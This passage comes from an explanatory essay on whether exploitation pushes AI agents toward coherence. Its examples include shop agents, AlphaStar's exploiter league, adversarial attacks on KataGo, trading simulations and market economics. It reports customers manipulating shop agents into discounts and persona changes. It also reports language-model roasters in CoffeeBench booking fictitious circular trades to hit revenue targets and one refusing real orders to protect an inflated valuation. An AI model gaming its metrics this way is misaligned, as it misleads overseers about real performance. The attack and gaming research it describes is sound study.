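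Graham regarded everything that broke as something to fix. Andon Labs later put more money at risk. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop in which the company gave a Claude-based agent, Luna, $100,000 and two human employees. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the parts that fail provide information about how far off full automation is. For companies that study agents, that information can be worth a loss of $1,000, but an ordinary shopkeeper would have less reason to continue.

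Neither phase of Project Vend trained a model on the shop's losses. In its first report, Anthropic suggested that developers might eventually use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions and discourage selling metal below cost. A customer's trick could then change the model's parameters, but only if someone noticed it, recorded it and turned it into a training task.

### Why the same trick works again

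A deployed language model's parameters normally stay the same, however its conversations turn out. Anything it knows about earlier customers has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. If a customer cheats the agent and the next session starts without a record of what happened, the agent can't learn from the loss.

The customer remembers earlier sessions, and so would another AI agent with a better memory. If a trick works in one session out of 20, someone who tries it in 50 sessions has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. After that, they can reuse the wording or pass it on.

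An agent that forgets earlier sessions also creates one of the few cases in which ordinary customers can profit from inconsistency without deceiving anyone. Suppose a shop's agent quotes $8, $10 or $12 at random for an item that costs the shop $9. The average quote would earn the shop $1, but a customer who opens a new session after each high quote will eventually pay $8, and the shop will lose $1. A consistent price of $10 would prevent this.

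Claudius could keep notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. A note helps only if the agent records the right lesson, finds it later and acts on it, and Claudius resumed its discounts even though it could keep notes. Luna also forgot things. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written itself. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agent is very good at a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. In a busy shop, the agent has to deal with many customers at once.

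Anthropic worked around the problem with compulsory procedures. People remembered what had gone wrong and added a rule to the instructions that applied to every later request. This works for tricks they have already seen, such as asking for a price before Claudius has checked the cost, but a rule about costs doesn't protect against forged meeting minutes.

A longer memory also carries risk. A reporter needed more than 140 messages to convince the newspaper's Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and a fresh session would have erased that progress. To Vima reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs think Claudius may have unravelled because its context window filled up, which made it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. Clearing the window removes the effect of an attacker's earlier messages, but also anything the agent learned from them.

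### What attackers push an agent to protect

In the shop, let o be the goods customers receive and c the money the shop gives up to supply them. A customer who talks Claudius into 25% off a bag of chips gets the same chips, so o stays the same while c rises. If the operator counts profit, S(o, c) falls and there is resource pressure. An attack that prolongs a task without changing the answer has the same form, with c measured in steps or tokens.

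Other attacks change o. A request for instructions for making something dangerous may use no more tokens than a request for a recipe, so any pressure to refuse it is outcome pressure. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions in the same month that it gave away a tungsten cube. A likely reason is that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests but not to protect a profit margin.

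Attackers go after what they can profit from, so the pressure on an agent depends on what it holds. An agent with a budget is pressed to guard its money, one with confidential files to guard its secrets, and one with a trading account to guard its position. An agent can guard these things without ranking all its other options consistently. The protection may not even change the agent. Wang and Saxena recommend that trading agents compare news from several sources, and that their operators enforce loss limits outside the model. Such a limit would keep a sale triggered by a false headline from growing too large, but the model would be just as vulnerable to the next one.

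Different attacks can also push c in opposite directions. An agent that might receive forged minutes needs to use more steps for checking, while one that might never stop needs to use fewer. Xu and colleagues found that models inclined to check their work exhaustively were especially vulnerable to some of the misleading texts. An operator who faces both dangers has to decide how much to check each request. For example, a call to the board is justified for a memo that sets every price to zero, but not for a request for a discount on a bag of chips.

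## Rival agents in self-play and trade

None of Claudius's customers ran a money pump in the strict sense, but they were people, and many were playing for fun. Other AI agents might search for inconsistencies more systematically. *Agency and Coherence*, a blog post labelled "spitballing", argues that they would.

The post describes a population of replicators (things that copy themselves), each with random reflexes for changing one situation into another. Some turn A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others never go in circles, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. In a lifeless environment, an inconsistent replicator loses only when it stumbles into a trap. Once coherent agents exist, they will look for its inconsistencies and treat it as a pool of resources. Most AI models, by contrast, train alone, in what the post calls a "solipsistic" world. According to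 the post, this should push them towards coherence more gently, though enough training could make up the difference.

A comment under the post objects that coherence can make an agent slower. Suppose a coherent agent takes one second per step, while a rival takes 0.99 seconds but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The rival has a slightly better than even chance of getting through 68 steps without a mistake (0.99⁶⁸ is about 0.505), so it wins most races up to that length. The commenter grants that this changes once some agent can exploit the mistakes, but such an agent has to arise first.

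### Opponents trained to find faults

In games, researchers can create a rival agent on purpose to act as the exploiter. StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Game-playing programs often learn through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. DeepMind illustrates a drawback of this method with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and each time it forgets how to beat a strategy it used to beat. The agent's goal is always to win, so the cycle comes from which strategy beats which rather than from a cyclic preference.

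Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the details of DeepMind's solution, a league of twelve agents that trained together for 44 days:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, tried to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

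From time to time, the system froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. It added a copy of a main exploiter when the exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached its time limit. The exploiter then restarted training from a version that had only learned to imitate humans. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

The exploiters' wins changed the main agents through the choice of opponents. A main agent played 35% of its games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past exploiters and old versions of main agents that it could no longer beat. For the 50%, the chance that agent A would face player B was proportional to

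(1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ

where p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2, and a main agent beats three frozen players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the third of them 71% of the time and the first about 1% of the time. An exploiter that has found a weakness therefore keeps coming back until the main agent learns to deal with it. Each win earned the main agent 1 and each loss −1, and training made the choices behind its losses less likely.

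In a smaller experiment on one map, Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters added. The main agents reached a rating of 1,540 when trained without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. Across the same three setups, a measure of the whole league's resistance to exploitation rose from 6% to 35% to 62%. Ratings alone can hide an agent's weakness against particular opponents. Agents trained by pure self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the main agents trained without exploiters, but their worst win rate against their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for those main agents.

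In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. The matches against humans are weaker evidence of this because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, which kept opponents from studying it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues stopped one round of matches early because players had begun to identify it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

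### A Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the adversaries learned from the games. An adversary could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position but had no access to its parameters.

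The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, where KataGo makes its first choice of move without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

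Researchers trained a second adversary against a version of the Go program KataGo that had been protected against the first. The training used about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also beat the ordinary version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched a huge number of positions.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
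|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes it more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary that beats it loses to human amateurs. An exploiter can therefore win by targeting one weakness, without being more coherent or more capable in general than its victim. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

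KataGo's weakness is less clearly an inconsistency. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. A bettor who knew the trick could win money at those odds, but this would not be a Dutch book in Gustafsson's sense, because the bettor would know something that KataGo had failed to work out. However, both players can see the whole board, and strict coherence requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one knows. The danger to the ring follows from the position and the rules, so KataGo is incoherent by that standard, as is any player who miscalculates.

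### What later defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, to 0 out of 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. The first row below shows the later version, the KataGo network of May 2024, which had practised on many more attack positions. For the second defence, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

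| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | Resisted the original adversary | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost only a few per cent of games | Lost 81% at 512 positions to one adversary, and 42% at 65,536 to another |
| Different neural network | Lost 2.5% at 512 positions | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions |

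The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used for the program it beat. Another adversary found a new weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network and could get it to give away two stones for no reason.

The nine-round defence resembles AlphaStar's league. KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each new adversary. But it did not learn to handle the ring in general. Most later attacks varied the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle, but each one could defeat KataGo again. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing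 power as defending against them.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused this weakness. A copy of KataGo misjudges the ring in the same way as KataGo does, so it doesn't attack the ring and KataGo never learns to protect it. KataGo had an opponent in every practice game and still missed a weakness that amateurs can learn to exploit. *Agency and Coherence* contrasts training alone with training among rivals, but leaves out how different the rivals are from the agent. Self-play removes only the weaknesses that its opponents find. AlphaStar's exploiters found more of them, but the humans who played AlphaStar had no frozen copy to practise against, so its results don't show that it would survive an attack like the one on KataGo.

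### Why a rival makes waste expensive

A training opponent can exploit only the inconsistencies that affect play in their game. For those inconsistencies, a dedicated exploiter meets the second condition better than ordinary training does, because it searches for a losing sequence that ordinary training would find only by chance. A copy of the agent may not find the sequence at all. The loss counts because it lowers the agent's reward, and in AlphaStar's league it led directly to correction. KataGo's adversaries beat a frozen program, so their wins led to correction only when somebody added the attacks to its training.

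Competition can make an agent lose by wasting resources, even when its reward doesn't penalize waste. AlphaStar was rewarded for winning, with no discount for time and no penalty for each step, so the reward by itself created only outcome pressure. But a StarCraft player who spends resources on buildings and then abandons them has a smaller army when the attack comes, so the chance of winning falls as the cost c rises, although c isn't in the reward. The agent in the earlier example that traded round a circle 11 times before delivering A still earned full reward because it had no competitor.

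The strength of this indirect resource pressure depends on the opponent. Waste may decide a game against an equal, but it doesn't change the result against a player that the agent always beats. The league's formula keeps the pressure up by giving such players zero weight. This is the best support from games for the claim that rivals punish incoherence more than a passive environment does. The pressure applies to any waste that affects the result, whatever its cause.

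### A circle of trades that drains neither trader

Trade differs from a game because both sides can gain. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market in which six language-model agents act as two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The agents could send messages, trade with anyone and resell what they bought. In the main test, each tried to maximise its own net income over 90 days. Nothing prevented a roaster from drawing the rival roaster into a cycle of trades that lost the rival money, but none of the models tested as a roaster ever traded with its rival or sent it a message.

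That changed when Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. The instructions said that an agent which missed the target would lose its job, and that profit would not count. When GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran both roasters, they agreed to sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kg, although consumers would pay no more than $30. Payment was due after 90 days, long after the end of the test. For each roaster, the exchange looked like this:

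| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Roasted coffee | 30 kg | 30 kg |
| Cash from the exchange | $0 | $0 |
| Owed by the rival | $0 | $30,000 |
| Owed to the rival | $0 | $30,000 |
| Revenue from the exchange | $0 | $30,000 |

As in a money pump, the trades end where they began. Here, however, neither trader has lost anything, because the two debts cancel. What fails is the measure. A board that uses revenue to judge whether a roaster is doing good business would see a success where there had been no business at all. (In the simulation, the board existed only as a few words in the instructions.)

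When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other roaster, it had the same target but rejected the deal, replying that the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Other models usually accepted. The table shows how many times in three runs each rival made an inflated circular trade with GPT-6 Astra. The last two columns are for a second experiment with a net income target.

| Rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at purchase price | Income target, stock revalued at the end |
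|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the income target, two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other 1 kg of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost. Each booked its sale as profit and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books at $12,000. One of them then turned away real orders from both retailers, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram first. Revaluing the stock at market prices made such trades rare, but the two agents then tried to influence the market price. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

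Greater consistency would not have prevented this, because an agent instructed to care only about revenue has every reason to make the trade. Training on this score would make the circular trading more common. One sentence in the instructions, either forbidding fraud or warning of an audit, was enough to end the trades at inflated prices. Each setting had only three runs, so the counts show tendencies rather than reliable rates.

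### Losing at the bargaining table

When agents in the coffee market lost to each other, the cause was hard bargaining. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as a roaster, partly because it offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking price, while other models offered 2% to 9% less. Farmers rejected more of its offers but then lowered their prices, and it paid about $4 per kg while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this lead as largely a transfer from the farms. A farmer who settles for $4 loses income but may still have consistent preferences.

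Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation of a larger version of such a market. Consumers' agents search for businesses, make enquiries and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The simulation measures how much both sides gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. A shortfall in those gains would not by itself show that an agent is inconsistent, since an agent can also do badly by searching too little or believing a false claim.

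*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) can separate some of these causes by comparing agents with a theoretical ideal. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer, who knew how much demand to expect, and a seller, who didn't. The buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. The surplus is the total profit the two could make from the best possible contract.

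The agents in Liang and Xu's study reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the surplus, ignoring any loss from delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the ideal solution. If each round makes the deal less valuable, this delay destroys 21% to 34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the two sides are. Liang and Xu treat the penalty for delay as a stress test, and agents that exchange offers within seconds might lose much less.

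The delay is a bargaining cost, not evidence of inconsistency. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more of the surplus before any charge for delay (98.9% against 91.0%). They seem to have used the extra rounds to find better contracts.

Another failure is closer to what coherence arguments describe. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The instructions included the profit formulas, so the agent could have worked out that refusing was better. Accepting was a dominated strategy in Yudkowsky's sense. But it was a single bad deal rather than a cycle, and an arithmetic error would explain it as well as an inconsistent valuation would.

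A stronger model often gets a larger share of the surplus, but not always. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Yet Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Earlier results also conflict. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that larger Qwen models got better deals as both buyers and sellers, while *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance across the models it tested.

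Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows the effect with real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, and in two of the four versions of the market, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than Haiku did, when the median price was $12. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35, which is weak bargaining rather than a money pump.

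### Why trading partners rarely correct an agent

Trading partners meet fewer of the four conditions than training opponents do. Most of these negotiations would not have exposed cyclic preferences, because an agent that only buys, or that sells an item once, never trades in a circle. The coffee market did allow circular trades, but the roasters arranged them together to meet their targets. A partner who wants a good price doesn't need to arrange a money pump if the agent will accept a bad offer.

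The loss counts because it costs the agent's owner money, but the owner may never find out. In Anthropic's survey, people rated deals by Opus and Haiku almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

When owners do notice, they can often limit the loss without changing the model. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that each contract makes a profit. They also found that the patience written into an agent's instructions affected how the surplus was divided more than any other factor they varied.

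If owners do act, the agent mainly faces resource pressure, more over money than computing time. It may have to take extra rounds to save a few dollars. Developers could also train a model on the deals it loses, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's defeats. Its trading partners would then become training opponents, and the model would learn to resist the tactics they had tried.

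## Markets

An agent that haggles with a single partner can lose by accepting a poor price, but in a market a rival may offer it a better one. Economists have nevertheless used money pumps to argue that inconsistent people matter little in markets. In one version, set out by Laibson (2018) in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, an inconsistent consumer makes trades that leave her poorer until she is bankrupt, so people like her play no important part in the economy.

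This argument claims both that arbitrageurs, traders who look for sure profits, take money from inconsistent traders and that inconsistent traders lose their wealth and disappear from the market. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone could lose a few pounds a year to arbitrageurs and still live comfortably on a salary, or go broke without anyone exploiting an inconsistency.

### Two sellers and a cyclic buyer

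Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences will pay up to 10p for each swap it wants. A lone seller charges 10p and collects 30p per round of three swaps. If a second seller offers the same swaps for 9p, the agent buys there instead, and the first seller has to lower its price to, say, 8p to win the buyer back. The undercutting stops when the price reaches the seller's cost of making a swap.

| | Price per swap | Buyer pays per round | Seller's profit per round |
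|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, swaps cost nothing to make | 10p | 30p | 30p |
| Two sellers, swaps cost nothing to make | 0p | 0p | 0p |
| Two sellers, each swap costs 1p to make | 1p | 3p | 0p |

With two sellers and free swaps, the buyer still trades in circles but loses nothing. If each swap costs a penny, the buyer pays 3p per round but nobody profits, much as nobody profited from Omohundro's agent driving around San Francisco Bay.

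Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand and everyone does what seems best to them at those prices, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. The theorem assumes that trading is free and that consumers' preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives another condition on preferences that can replace time-separability. Consumers may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including wrong ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trades are costly, Dutch books become plausible, but only for people who mispredict their own behaviour.

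The theorem is about people who change their minds over time. It does not strictly cover the cyclic buyer, who has no favourite among three items at equal prices and so no choice that "seems best". Laibson's own example is a consumer who has 3 units of goods for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three. On each day, she gives every later day half the weight of the current one:

- On day one she maximises ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).
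- On day two she maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day one, therefore, she cares equally about days two and three, and she wrongly expects to feel the same way tomorrow.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One arbitrageur, first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One arbitrageur, second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competing arbitrageurs, first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
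| Competing arbitrageurs, second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A single arbitrageur offers her the least she will accept. On day one, she likes the smoother plan just as much as her original one, although it contains less. On day two, she wants more for that day, and he takes another cut for rearranging the plan again. She ends with less on every day, and he has a third of a unit. When arbitrageurs compete, she can exchange a unit on any day for a unit on any other. She still changes her mind, but she gets back to where she started. If everyone trades at the same unchanging prices, each trade exchanges goods of equal market value, so no series of trades can leave anyone with less of everything.

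Competition between arbitrageurs makes prices consistent. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains a result from finance that closely resembles the Dutch book theorem. Either somebody can make a sure profit from a set of assets, or each asset's price is a weighted sum of what it would pay in each possible outcome, with the same weights for every asset. Once arbitrageurs have used up the sure profits, the prices look like the valuations of one coherent agent, although the people trading at those prices can be as inconsistent as before.

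### Losses that competition leaves in place

A consumer who is protected from Dutch books can still get bad results. Laibson gives the same consumer 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days one, two and three. In a competitive market, she first trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then to 3, 2 and 1. She ends up with more on day one than she began with, so this is not a Dutch book. But by her own standards on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading.

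Competing firms can also keep charging people for their mistakes. Laibson describes a model of hidden fees that he developed with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, half the customers overlook $90 in extra fees, and the other half avoid them. The fees bring in $45 per customer on average, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $55. The careless customers pay $145, the careful ones pay $55 and go to a little trouble to avoid the fees, and the bank breaks even. A rival that charged $100 with no hidden fees would not attract the careful customers. If it explained the fees to the careless ones, they would stay at the old bank and avoid the fees too.

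Laibson calls this the curse of education, because teaching a customer about the fees makes her unprofitable. The careless customers have overlooked a price, so they are ignorant rather than inconsistent. But the firms best placed to notice an inconsistent customer's mistake would also have no reason to correct it.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who look at one earlier buyer of a lottery ticket and buy if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs 50p and pays 51p nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. It returns 45.9p on average, so buyers lose about 4p each, yet nine out of ten observers will see a buyer who won and will buy a ticket themselves. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own. This result does not contradict Laibson and Yariv's theorem, which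 is about a different mistake, misjudging one's own future behaviour. The lottery is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because the buyer usually gains a penny, loses only on average, and would refuse the ticket if he knew the odds.

### What arbitrageurs could take from supermarket shoppers

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, estimated how much money an arbitrageur could extract from real consumers. Recall the shopper who spent £10 on apples and pears on each of two days, when the other day's basket would have cost her £8. An arbitrageur could sell her the basket she wanted each day and buy the other one for himself. After two days he would have the same stock as before and £4 more. The money-pump index divides that profit by what the shopper spent. If she buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the index is

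[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

which here is £4 out of £20, or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four shops in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for cycles of two, three or four periods. They found at least one cycle for 396 of the households. The index was typically about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213.

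The 6% applies only to spending in the periods that make up a cycle. The median household contradicted itself in just two of the 325 pairs of periods. If those two pairs covered four different periods, the extractable money would be a little under 1% of the household's food spending over the two years. Even this amount may come from errors in the data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. When they allowed for errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, none of the cycles was big enough to show that a shopper was inconsistent, although their test is biased towards finding no inconsistency.

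Nobody ran these pumps, and Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur "a fictional character". They take no position on whether real arbitrageurs drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. A shopper can still lose money without an arbitrageur. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove that the most an arbitrageur could extract from a shopper equals the least she must have overpaid for the satisfaction she got, whichever utility function she has from a broad class. For the buyer of apples and pears, that amount is the £4 she would have saved by buying the two baskets in the opposite order. The index therefore measures waste, and any pressure from that waste is resource pressure.

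Lanier and colleagues' measure can also count money that could be made from people whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a shopper buys one loaf before payday, when bread costs £1, and two loaves after payday, when bread costs £2. An arbitrageur who bought two loaves at £1 and one at £2 could sell her the same loaves at the prices she paid and make £1. She would have saved money by buying more bread before payday, but she had only £1 to spend.

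### When the better forecaster gets richer

The second claim, which economists call the market selection hypothesis, is that bad traders disappear even if no one runs a money pump. Armen Alchian compared economic competition with evolution in 1950. In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that traders with wrong beliefs would lose their money, leaving rational traders with most of the wealth and the power to set prices.

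Suppose Ana and Ben bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ana believes the chance of heads is 60%, and Ben believes it is 50%. They start with £50 each, and before every toss each stakes all their money, divided between heads and tails according to their beliefs. On the first toss, Ana puts £30 on heads and £20 on tails, and Ben puts £25 on each. They then split the £100 in proportion to their stakes on the winning side. If the coin lands heads, Ana gets 30/55 of it, or £54.55. If it lands tails, she gets 20/45, or £44.44.

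Each head multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After n tosses with h heads, the ratio is

1.2ʰ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ʰ

The table shows Ana's share of their combined wealth when 60% of the tosses are heads. In the last column, Ana spends 5% of her money on herself before each toss and Ben spends 2%.

| Tosses | Heads | Ana's share if neither spends anything | Ana's share if she spends 5% and Ben 2% |
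|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 55% | 47% |
| 100 | 60 | 88% | 25% |
| 300 | 180 | 99.8% | 4% |

When neither spends anything, Ben ends up with almost nothing, even though his beliefs are coherent (his probabilities for heads and tails add up to 100%). He loses because his forecast is inaccurate, and Ana doesn't need to know what he believes or arrange a particular series of bets. A trader with inconsistent beliefs would lose this way only if the inconsistency made the bets worse. In the last column the result is reversed because Ana, though still the better forecaster, spends her winnings faster than they come in.

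Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a general version for economies with complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. In these economies, whether a trader survives depends only on their beliefs and their discount factor, which is the weight they give to later consumption. Among equally patient traders, markets favour those who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and who gave the truth some chance from the start. Among these, traders with fewer unknown quantities to learn do better.

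Blume and Easley show that the hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets. One reason is that traders may have no way to bet on their forecasts. If Ana predicts next year's harvest better than Ben but they can't trade on it, she can't profit from his mistake. Wrong beliefs can even make someone richer by changing how much they save. A farmer who wrongly expects a famine may save so much that he ends up with more than a neighbour who forecasts correctly. How much he saves depends on how strongly he dislikes a bad year. This may be why Blume and Easley find that survival can also depend on traders' payoff functions, which describe how much they value different levels of consumption.

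### Survival through risk

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) describes another way for mistaken traders to prosper. Noise traders act on false beliefs about the market, in this case about how much returns vary. A trader who underestimates that variation buys more of a risky asset, and risky assets usually pay more on average.

Suppose shares return μ = 6 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation σ of 20 points. For an investor who keeps a fraction x of their wealth in shares, wealth typically grows faster than cash by about

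xμ − x²σ²/2

A cautious investor who understands the risk puts half her money in shares and earns about 2.5% a year more than she would in cash. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size puts in all his money and earns about 4% more. After a century, he typically has around four and a half times as much as she does. De Long and colleagues find that noise traders like him can, with a probability close to one, end up with a large share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and consume more.

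This model assumes that the noise traders do not affect prices. Later models that include this effect, and in which traders consume over time, have tended to support the selection hypothesis when markets are complete. The cautious investor has also made no mistake, because she prefers a safer path and accepts a smaller fortune in exchange.

Noise traders who affect prices can discourage the arbitrageurs who are supposed to take their money. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), the noise traders' changing opinions are themselves a risk. An arbitrageur who bets that an overpriced share will fall loses money if the noise traders become even more enthusiastic first. Arbitrageurs therefore bet cautiously, and an asset's price can stay far from its value.

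Survival thus depends on a trader's beliefs, saving and risk-taking, none of which requires wanting any particular thing. In a complete market, a trader saving up for a hospital and one saving up for a yacht have the same prospects if they are equally accurate and equally patient. The market puts pressure on how traders manage their resources, but not on what they use them for. Patience comes closest to an exception, because traders who want things later outlast traders who want them now, but an agent can be patient by postponing almost any goal. A trader can also get what it wants without surviving. In the last column of the table, Ana has nearly vanished from the market, but she has spent her money on things she wanted.

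### Language models in asset markets

Researchers have begun to put language models into the artificial markets that economists use to study human traders. Henning, Ojha and colleagues gave each agent 100 units of cash and four shares in *LLM Trading* (2025). Cash earned 5% per period, each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and after 30 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 equaled the interest on 14 units of cash.

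In markets of 20 copies of the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, while GPT-3.5's prices rose steadily without a crash. All four stayed far closer to 14 than the average human market did. Henning and colleagues then mixed six models, with four copies of each, in three markets.

| Model | Average final wealth |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 689.56 |
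| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 688.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 680.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 674.42 |
| GPT-4o | 671.36 |
| Grok-2 | 668.51 |

Trading only moved cash and shares between agents, so an agent that never traded would have finished with the overall average, about 679. Compared with that average, the worst model lost 1.5% and the best gained 1.6%. GPT-4o, which priced the asset almost perfectly among its own copies, finished second from last. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and three markets are too few to rank them, but the results show no sign that sensible traders were profiting at the others' expense.

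Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where agents forecast prices and did not trade themselves. Six agents acted as advisers to pension funds for 50 periods. The price was

pₜ = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

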